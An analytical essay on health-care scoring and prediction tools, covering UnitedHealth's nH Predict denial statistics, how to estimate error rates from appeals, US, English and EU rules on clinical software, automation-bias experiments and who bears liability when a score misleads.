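In October 2024 the majority staff of the US Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations published *Refusal of Recovery*, a report on how Medicare Advantage insurers handle post-acute care. *Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses and Production of Documents* (2026) cites the report's main finding about UnitedHealth, that its denial rate for post-acute care rose from 8.7% in 2019 to 22.7% in 2022. For comparison, Medicare Advantage insurers together denied about 6% of advance approval requests for all kinds of care in 2023.

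The increase is large enough to need an explanation. If the 2019 denial rate had still been right in 2022, about 62% of the 2022 denials would have been unjustified. But the company may have approved some unnecessary stays in 2019, and the pandemic changed which patients needed care and where they could get it.

The figures also don't distinguish the software's effect from that of the people using it. naviHealth began reviewing care for UnitedHealth's plans in July 2019, so the forecasts and a new review operation started together. The Senate figures cover requests for advance approval, including those for rehabilitation hospitals, where Druga says naviHealth does not use nH Predict. Much of the lawsuit, however, is about payments that stopped during a stay.

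The company's records could provide a better test. Reviewers stopped running the reports for admission requests in May 2023, so researchers could compare denial rates for nursing facilities just before and after that month. A sudden fall would suggest that the reports had contributed to denials, provided nothing else changed at the same time.

### The alleged 90% error rate

The best-known claim about nH Predict is that it has a "90% error rate". The plaintiffs say this at the start of the complaint, but the basis they give later is that over 90% of denials are reversed on appeal. They allege this "upon information and belief", a legal phrase for something they believe but can't yet prove. The company denies the allegation and suggests that the figure describes the whole market.

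The plaintiffs also state that only about 0.2% of patients appeal, but that figure comes from a study of a different kind of insurance, the plans sold through the Affordable Care Act's marketplaces. *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands* (Potter, 2026) gives more relevant figures from the health research organisation KFF. Medicare Advantage insurers denied 3.2 million requests for advance approval in 2023. Patients appealed about 12% of these denials and won more than 80% of the appeals.

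Patients therefore appealed about 120 of every 1,000 denials and won about 96 of those appeals. The overall error rate depends almost entirely on how many of the other 880 denials, which went unchallenged, were wrong. In the table, a reversed denial counts as an error and an upheld one as correct.

| Share of unchallenged denials that were wrong | Wrong denials per 1,000 | Overall error rate |
|---|---|---|
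| None | 96 | 9.6% |
| 10% | 184 | 18.4% |
| 50% | 536 | 53.6% |
| 80% | 800 | 80.0% |
| All | 976 | 97.6% |

An 80% success rate on appeal is thus compatible with an overall error rate from about 10% to 98%. The plaintiffs' figures give a wider range, from 0.18% to 99.98%. As with delirium at Mount Sinai, results from the checked cases can't be assumed to hold for the unchecked ones.

Unchallenged denials could be wrong more or less often than appealed ones. Patients with strong cases and supportive doctors are more likely to appeal, which would make appealed denials wrong more often than average. But people who are confused, exhausted or without family may not appeal even when the insurer is plainly wrong. Both effects are hard to estimate without looking at the cases.

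Appeal outcomes are also an imperfect sign of error. A reviewer who reverses a denial may have seen records that the insurer lacked, and an upheld denial can still be wrong. Glennette Kell, another plaintiff, won her first appeal in September 2023 after the insurer stopped paying for her care. She lost the next one two weeks later, although by her account she still couldn't walk. Reviewers rejected Carol Clemens's appeal in December 2023. According to the complaint, she fell three days after going home, and three days later she was in hospital with bleeding around the brain.

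Several other plaintiffs lost appeals too. That could happen even if patients win 90% of appeals, because people who win quickly have less reason to sue. The plaintiffs are therefore no more representative than the patients who appeal.

To measure the error rate, researchers would need a random sample of all denials, whether or not anyone appealed. Independent clinicians would judge whether each patient still qualified, using the records available on the day of the decision. The clinicians should not know the forecast or the insurer's decision, and researchers should add approved stays to the sample so that the clinicians couldn't guess the decision. Two clinicians should rate each case, since experts disagree. With 400 denials, the margin of error would be about five percentage points.

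Even this would measure the accuracy of the insurer's decisions, not of nH Predict, because a physician can wrongly end a stay when the forecast was right or ignore a bad forecast. To judge the software, researchers would also need the clinicians to estimate how many days each patient needed, and then compare those estimates with the forecasts.

### Why an average is a poor rule for one patient

A forecast can be right on average and still be wrong for many individuals. Suppose ten similar patients need 8, 10, 11, 12, 14, 15, 17, 20, 28 and 45 days in a facility. The average is 18 days, so software that forecasts 18 days for each of them has an average error of zero. But if the insurer stops paying on day 18, three patients lose 39 days of care between them, more than a fifth of what the group needed.

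Patients who recover early go home early anyway, so using the average stay as a limit can only take days away. The errors therefore don't cancel out. The patients still in the facility on day 18 are mostly those recovering slowly, so a forecast made at admission is least suitable for the people whose care it would end. By then, a therapist's notes from that week are much better evidence.

The plaintiffs allege that naviHealth told staff to keep stays within 1% of the forecast, which the company denies. For a patient with an 18-day forecast, 1% is about four hours, so such a target makes sense only as an average over many patients. It would still put pressure on individual decisions, because a coordinator who let that patient stay for 45 days would have to offset the extra 27 days with shorter stays for others.

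Using a forecast to schedule a review requires much less proof than using it to end care. If a coordinator checks on a patient on day 15 and finds that she still needs daily therapy, the early check has only taken a little staff time. If the insurer wrongly stops paying, she may go home and fall, or her family may spend its savings. Suppose that wrongly ending coverage once is as bad as nine stays that last longer than necessary. By the threshold rule, the insurer should then end coverage only if it is at least 90% sure that the patient no longer qualifies. In the example, only seven of the ten patients are ready to leave by day 18. By day 28, nine are ready, which meets the 90% threshold, but ending coverage then would still be wrong for the patient who needs 45 days.

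### Federal rules on algorithms

Federal regulations already require insurers to decide each case individually. According to a 2025 summary of the rule by the US District Court for the District of Minnesota, an insurer must decide whether care is reasonable or necessary, taking account of the patient's medical history, the physician's recommendations and the clinical notes. CMS adopted this wording in April 2023, after Lokken was denied care, and it applies to coverage from January 2024.

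In February 2024, CMS issued guidance on how the rule applies to algorithms. Insurers may use software to help decide on coverage, but they break the rule if they base a decision on a large data set instead of the patient's own circumstances. CMS gave the example of post-acute care, where an insurer may use software to predict the length of a stay but can't end the care because of that prediction alone. It must first reassess the patient and find that they no longer qualify.

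Later that year, CMS proposed a further rule that would have required insurers to ensure fair access to care when they use AI or other automated systems. It left the proposal out of the final rule in April 2025 but did not withdraw the earlier guidance.

The guidance prohibits denying care based on a forecast alone, but a forecast can still influence the decision. An insurer can use it to set the date of the reassessment, and a physician who knows the forecast may read an ambiguous note as a sign of recovery. A physician's signature doesn't rule out this influence. An auditor could look for it by checking whether denials cluster around the forecast date among patients whose notes show no improvement that week.

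## Who is responsible when a score is wrong

Nearly every health score leaves the final decision to a person, and UnitedHealth Group makes that point in defending nH Predict. But when a wrong score leads to harm, several people and companies usually had a chance to prevent it. How much blame each deserves depends on what they could have known and done at the time.

### One missed infection

Suppose the hypothetical 86-year-old woman whose NEWS2 total stayed at 2 during an infection lives in an English residential home with no nurse. Her daughter visits and tells a carer that her mother has stopped eating and isn't herself. The carer takes the readings, and an app calculates a score of 2, the same as always. The carer rings the family doctor, who asks for the score and advises checking again in the morning. By morning she has severe pneumonia, and she dies in hospital.

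The app's arithmetic was correct. It gave false reassurance because her readings, though unusual for her, were still within NEWS2's fixed limits.

| | Could have known | Could have done |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer | NEWS2 misses more illness in frail people, and the app already held her earlier readings | Displayed the change from her usual readings, and warned users that a low score doesn't rule out illness |
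| Care-home company | The home had no nurse to assess her | Told staff in writing that worry alone is reason enough to get help, and reviewed earlier missed cases |
| Family doctor | Her blood pressure and temperature had changed | Asked for the readings and her usual values, or visited |
| Carer | She was behaving differently | Repeated the readings that evening, and rung again or called an ambulance |
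| Daughter | Her mother wasn't herself | Asked to speak to the doctor, or called an ambulance |

The manufacturer was furthest from the bedside but could have prevented the most harm, because one change to the screen would reach every home that uses the app. The care-home company had a clearer warning, because a registered nurse is needed even at a total score of 2, and the company had introduced the score in a building with no registered nurse.

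The doctor was the only person who had both the training to interpret the readings and a chance to ask for them. The carer could have insisted, but had less authority than the doctor. The daughter knew her mother best, yet she may never have seen the score or learned that concern should override it. Few relatives would call an ambulance after a doctor had advised waiting.

### Safety standards in England

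England has two safety standards that might have prevented this death. DCB0129 applies to manufacturers of health software, and DCB0160 to the organisations that use it. NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160* lists social care providers among those organisations, along with hospitals and general practices. Both standards have legal force under the Health and Social Care Act 2012, and the current versions date from 2018.

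Under DCB0129, the manufacturer must look for ways its product could harm patients, document how it has dealt with each one, and appoint a clinical safety officer. For a NEWS2 app, the hazards should include a low score in a frail resident who is ill. Under DCB0160, the care-home company must assess the risks in its own setting. In this case, it should have asked what would happen if a resident with a low score fell ill when only carers were on duty.

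A small company may struggle to appoint a clinical safety officer, because the officer has to be a registered clinician and many residential homes employ none. The standards are about controlling hazards, so a manufacturer can comply without a trial showing that its score helps patients. NHS England is reviewing both standards, and the consultation closed on 11 September 2026, according to its *Clinical Risk Management*.

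### The American device test

In the United States, a manufacturer's duties depend largely on whether its software is a medical device. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts some decision support from that definition, as the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains. To qualify, the software must meet all four of these criteria:

- It does not process a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test, or a pattern or signal from a measuring device.
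- It displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's record or a guideline.
- It supports a health professional's decisions about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
- It lets the professional review the basis of each recommendation independently, so that they don't have to rely mainly on the software.

On 6 January 2026 the FDA replaced its 2022 guidance on how it interprets these criteria. According to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), the main relaxation is that the FDA will no longer enforce device rules against software that gives a single recommendation, if only one is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. The next day the agency also withdrew its guidance on the clinical evaluation of medical software, according to JD Supra's *"Deregulation" on the Menu*.

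The guidance isn't binding, and the exemption still has limits. Katten's *FDA Clinical Decision Support Software Guidance Refresh* advises companies to expect device regulation if their software interprets images or signals, gives time-critical instructions or doesn't show its logic. An electronic frailty index that lists the deficits it counts could plausibly qualify for the exemption. PainChek can't qualify because it interprets face scans, and the FDA regulates the app as a device. An alert that calls a team to a deteriorating patient probably wouldn't qualify either, because it is time-critical.

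The exemption is also limited to software for health professionals. CITI Program, a training provider, notes that software for patients and caregivers is generally still a device. The same vital-signs app could therefore be exempt if intended for nurses but a device if intended for unlicensed carers. This distinction is sensible because carers are less able to check the basis of a recommendation.

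In practice, regulation doesn't always match risk. Toro-Tobon and colleagues note in *Clinician in the loop* (2026) that hospitals often develop their own emergency-department risk scores, which are often unregulated. Patients may then depend entirely on the hospital's own checks.

### The duty to look for age discrimination

Another American rule, Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, prohibits discrimination in health programmes that receive federal money, whether or not the tool they use is a device. Its regulation on decision tools, 45 CFR 92.210, covers hospitals, other providers and health insurers, according to Crowell & Moring's *HHS Applies Discrimination Prohibitions to Use of Automated and Non-Automated Patient Care*. The regulation applies to paper forms as well as software.

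*Nondiscrimination in the use of patient care decision support tools*, reproduced by CustomsMobile, prohibits discrimination based on race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability through the use of these tools. Organisations also have an ongoing duty to make reasonable efforts to identify tools that use any of these characteristics as inputs. They must then make reasonable efforts to reduce the risk of discrimination from each tool they identify.

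Nearly every score for older people uses age, often for good reason, because the risk of stroke or dementia rises with age. A hospital can keep using these scores, but it should check whether they work as well for patients aged 90 as for those aged 70.

The rule is weak because the duty to search depends on a tool's inputs, not its errors. NEWS2 doesn't use age or disability, but it misses poor outcomes more often in frail people than in others. A hospital that reviewed only tools that use either input would overlook this difference. The general prohibition might still apply, but someone would first have to measure the difference.

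Insurers have a further duty under Medicare's rules, which prohibit them from ending care because of a forecast alone.

### Device law and the AI Act in the European Union

Under Rule 11 of the EU's Medical Device Regulation, software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment is in Class IIa or higher, so an independent body must assess it before sale. It is in Class IIb if the decisions could cause a serious deterioration in health, and in Class III if they could cause death or irreversible harm. Software for monitoring vital signs is in Class IIb if changes in those signs could mean immediate danger. The care-home app would probably be at least Class IIb if the manufacturer sold it in the EU.

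The AI Act adds duties for "high-risk" systems, which include AI in medical devices that need an independent assessment. Manufacturers must design these systems so that people can understand their limits, stay alert to automation bias and override the output. Organisations that use the systems must monitor them, report serious incidents and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. A care home would arguably fail the authority requirement if it assigned oversight to a carer whom no doctor would listen to.

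These duties aren't yet in force. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules* reports that a regulation published on 24 July 2026 postponed them. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The later date covers medical devices, so hospitals and nursing homes have until then to comply for most of the scores they use on patients. Software that public bodies use to decide who is eligible for health services falls under the December 2027 date.

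Even then, the AI Act may not apply to the app in the example. The Act's definition of AI excludes software that only carries out rules written by people, such as the rules for adding up NEWS2 points. A model such as Mount Sinai's, which learned from past patients, would count as AI.

### Product liability from 9 December 2026

Regulations like these are meant to prevent harm, while product liability law determines whether a manufacturer must compensate people harmed by its product. The EU's new Product Liability Directive explicitly covers software and AI. An injured person must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the harm, but not that the manufacturer was careless.

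Proving even that much could be very hard for a family that can't inspect the software. The directive therefore eases the burden of proof when a case is too technically complex, according to EUbusiness. It also broadens the duty to disclose evidence, according to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive*. Manufacturers can't use a contract to exclude their liability for defective software.

Member states must have the directive in national law by 9 December 2026. Reed Smith explains that a correction to the text settled that the directive covers products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December. Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) points out that older products stay under the previous rules unless they are substantially modified. Many scores already in use will therefore remain under the old law for now, and two patients harmed by the same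 software could have different rights, depending on when it was installed or updated.

The directive would not guarantee compensation in a case like the invented one. The app calculated NEWS2 correctly, so the family would have to argue that people could reasonably expect a safer design, such as one that displayed changes from a resident's usual readings. The argument is plausible but far from certain to succeed.

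The daughter could not use the directive anyway, because it doesn't apply in England. (Northern Ireland must implement it, according to CMS's *Transposition Time*.) English product liability law dates from 1987, and Mondaq's *Doctors, Bots and the Buck* explains that courts have held that software alone is not a "product" under it. A scanner with built-in AI might count as a product, but an app that a home has downloaded probably doesn't.

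### Whether a human check catches errors

The fourth American criterion and the AI Act's oversight duties both depend on the assumption that people who understand what software is doing can catch its mistakes. Experiments in which researchers deliberately gave clinicians wrong advice provide little support for that assumption.

*Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (2023), by Sarah Jabbour and colleagues, tested how AI predictions affected diagnoses by 457 American hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants. According to McKnight's Senior Living, each participant judged written cases of acute respiratory failure, estimating how likely pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease were. They had no help with two cases, a standard model's predictions for three and a deliberately biased model's predictions for another three. Accuracy rose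 by 4.4 percentage points when participants saw the standard model's predictions with explanations, and fell by 11.3 points when they saw the biased predictions.

About half the participants received explanations of what the model had relied on. Some of these exposed the fault by showing the biased model responding to low bone density in patients over 80, which is irrelevant to the diagnosis. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* reports that the explanations still did not prevent the loss of accuracy.

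A later experiment is closer to the care-home case because it tested whether people could recognise a deteriorating patient. Dane Morey, Mike Rayo and David Woods describe it in *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (AI Frontiers, 2025). They asked 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses to review ten past intensive-care cases and rate their concern about each patient. Participants worked without AI, with an AI prediction of the risk of an emergency, with AI notes highlighting the relevant data, or with both.

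The researchers measured how well these ratings separated emergencies from other cases. Compared with working alone, participants did 53% to 67% better when the predictions were most accurate and 96% to 120% worse when they were most misleading. At 100% worse, participants would have been equally concerned about emergencies and other cases, and at 120% worse they were more concerned about patients who were not emergencies. These figures cover only the most accurate and most misleading predictions, so they don't show how often a tool in actual use would mislead nurses this badly.

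Adding the notes to the prediction made no significant difference. The software showed its prediction as a solid red bar, which Rayo said overwhelmed any effect the notes had (*How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings*, Ohio State University, 2025). A home that displays a large green "2" might have a similar problem.

Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses (2026), in *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, had 59 registered nurses and nine physicians each accept or reject AI advice on 21 invented cases. The advice was wrong in 11 of the cases, and participants learned after every case whether it had been right. On average they trusted the wrong advice less, but even with this feedback they accepted 374 of 748 wrong recommendations (50%). They also rejected 112 of 680 correct ones (16%).

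We can use these rates to estimate when such a check reduces errors. Suppose that software gives 1,000 recommendations and 100 are wrong. The clinicians would reject 50 of the wrong ones and about 148 of the 900 correct ones. That would leave about 198 errors, compared with 100 if they had simply followed the software. By this count, the check reduces errors only if more than about a quarter of the advice is wrong.

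The calculation is only a warning, because people would probably reject less advice from software that was usually right. A nurse who rejects correct advice may also reach a good decision another way. The study was also limited because its participants came from a paid online panel that didn't verify their licences, and because the researchers counted 50 missing answers as rejections.

### Training, experience and warnings

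Training does not seem to solve the problem. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 randomised trial in Pakistan of 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. Each physician diagnosed six written cases and could consult advice from ChatGPT. For half the physicians, the researchers had inserted errors into the advice on three of the cases.

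Physicians given error-free advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 73.3% for those given partly wrong advice. If the errors affected only the three altered cases, the second group averaged about 62% on those cases. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70% of participants consulted the advice, so the drop was probably larger among those who read it. Because everyone had taken the course, the trial can't show whether the course helped, but it did not stop wrong advice from lowering scores.

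Experience offers some protection against wrong suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review from October 2026, describes an earlier study in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions they believed came from AI. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from about 80% to 20% among inexperienced readers and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones.

Warnings may work better than explanations. *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition* reports three experiments in which telling people about the risk of error reduced the influence of wrong advice. But the participants were classifying tissue samples for invented diseases, so they could not draw on clinical knowledge. On a ward, staff might soon stop reading a warning that appears with every score.

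None of these experiments included unlicensed care staff or family carers. Both groups know less about disease than the participants did, so they might be more likely to accept a wrong score. But they also know the resident, which the participants could not, and this might help them notice that something is wrong. An experiment could test this by teaching carers the usual habits of simulated residents and then giving them misleading scores for those residents.

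### The case for holding the clinician responsible

Under the Bolam test, English courts don't find a doctor negligent if a responsible body of doctors would have acted the same way, even if the decision turned out badly. A later case, Bolitho, added that the body's opinion must withstand logical analysis. In July 2026 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an expert legal group whose statements don't bind the courts, concluded that these principles also apply to AI. Clyde & Co's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026) explains that software can't be legally liable, and that clinicians and other professionals who use a tool without understanding it, or without overseeing its output, risk a finding of negligence.

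*Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI* (Berz, 2026) argues that the clinician should remain the legally accountable decision-maker. Because a score describes what tends to happen in a group, a clinician still has to decide what is reasonable for one patient, and can combine the score with the patient's history and other tests to do so. If following software were always a sufficient defence, clinicians would have less reason to assess the patient independently.

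The invented case supports this view, because the doctor didn't need to understand any software to ask what the blood pressure had been the week before. Expert witnesses might well say that no responsible doctor would rely on a total of 2 when both the carer and the daughter were worried, especially since concern is supposed to override a low score.

Berz thinks the clinician should not bear all the responsibility. In her account, a clinician can have a duty to follow software only if regulators have approved it, a body such as NICE has endorsed it, and the clinician can understand in clinical terms why it produced the result. A doctor who follows an endorsed tool within its intended use would normally be acting reasonably.

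### The case against

The opposing argument is that clinicians take the blame for faults they can't see. Lawton, Morgan and Porter (2024) named this problem in *Clinicians risk becoming 'liability sinks' for artificial intelligence*. The Medical Protection Society, which defends doctors against claims and so has an interest in the outcome, makes a similar argument in a report covered by Pulse's *Government urged to change law to reduce GP liability for AI errors*. A doctor who follows wrong advice becomes the obvious person to sue, while outdated product law may protect the developer.

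A doctor who rejects correct advice also risks liability. Toro-Tobon and colleagues give the example of a specialist who judges a thyroid nodule harmless when AI flags it as probable cancer. Accepting the flag could lead to a needless biopsy. Overriding it means writing a justification, and if the software was right, the specialist may be liable for the delay.

The doctor of the woman in the care home could end up in this position. If staff who don't know her reported a total of 8, which is normal for her, a doctor who does know her would rightly decline to send her to hospital. But if she turned out to be seriously ill that day, her family's lawyer would have a record of the doctor dismissing an emergency score.

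That doctor would have a reasonable defence if the notes explained why the score was misleading for her. Berz accepts that staff have good reason to depart from a tool's advice when the patient differs from those it was designed for, but not when they merely feel uneasy. This standard is fair to a doctor with time to write, but harder on a carer, whose best evidence may be that unease. It may also encourage staff to accept scores, since rejecting one means writing a paragraph instead of tapping once.

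The dispute depends mainly on whether a competent clinician could have noticed the fault, and the experiments suggest that many would not. A court could hold clinicians to a standard that few of them meet, or it could decide that relying on the score was reasonable, in which case the claim against the clinician fails. Clyde & Co point out that the patient would then have to claim against the developer, which is difficult in England if the product is only software. The patient may therefore bear the loss, a risk that is easy to miss when clinicians are described as a "liability sink".

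A family must also show that better care would probably have prevented the harm, and this is harder to prove the sicker the resident already was. If prompt antibiotics would have given the woman only a 45% chance of survival, a claim over her death would normally fail even if the doctor had been careless. Courts can sometimes accept that negligence materially contributed to the damage, and the taskforce sees no reason in principle to exclude AI cases from that approach.

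Other countries have no settled answer either. BMJ Future Health (2026) cites a World Health Organization survey in which only four of 50 European member states had liability standards for harm caused by AI.

### Shared liability, contracts and monitoring

The Medical Protection Society wants the government to change the law so that developers share liability. The EU's directive partly does this, and the Law Commission, which advises on law reform in England and Wales, is reviewing whether "product" should include software. Clyde & Co expected a consultation by the end of 2026 but warned that any change could take much longer. Shared liability would give manufacturers a financial reason to fix faults that only they can fix. It would do less about a low score that is correct by the published rules, because the manufacturer could say it had followed them.

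An NHS trust has a duty to its patients that it can't pass to a supplier, so it must usually compensate them even if the software was defective. In 2013 the UK Supreme Court said that institutions are likely to owe care-home residents such a duty too. An employer is also generally liable for its staff's negligence, so the daughter would probably sue the care-home company and not the carer. Providers and suppliers can agree in advance, by contract, how to divide these costs. Clyde & Co advise providers to negotiate an indemnity, under which the supplier repays them. A large hospital may be able to insist on one, but a single care home will probably have to accept the supplier's standard terms.

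Either route depends on records. Berz argues that courts may draw conclusions against a party that fails to keep or disclose information it controlled. In this case the important records would be the readings, the app version, what its screen displayed and what the carer told the doctor. If the company kept only the total of 2, even its own staff would find it hard to establish what went wrong.

Institutional monitoring is the most useful of these remedies because it can prevent the next case. *NAVIGATE‐AI Nursing Framework*, a review from October 2026, recommends that hospitals track near misses and overrides, and that nurses be able to report faults without fear of punishment. It adds that nurses should not be solely accountable for a system's limitations. Carers, who have less power to object, should have the same protection.

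A care-home company could start by listing, each month, the residents who went to hospital as emergencies and looking up their last score beforehand. If 35 of 60 had scored below 5, the usual threshold for an urgent response, managers would know that the threshold had missed more than half of them. They could then change the instructions to staff and send the figures to the manufacturer, which would find it much harder to claim that it had not known about the problem.
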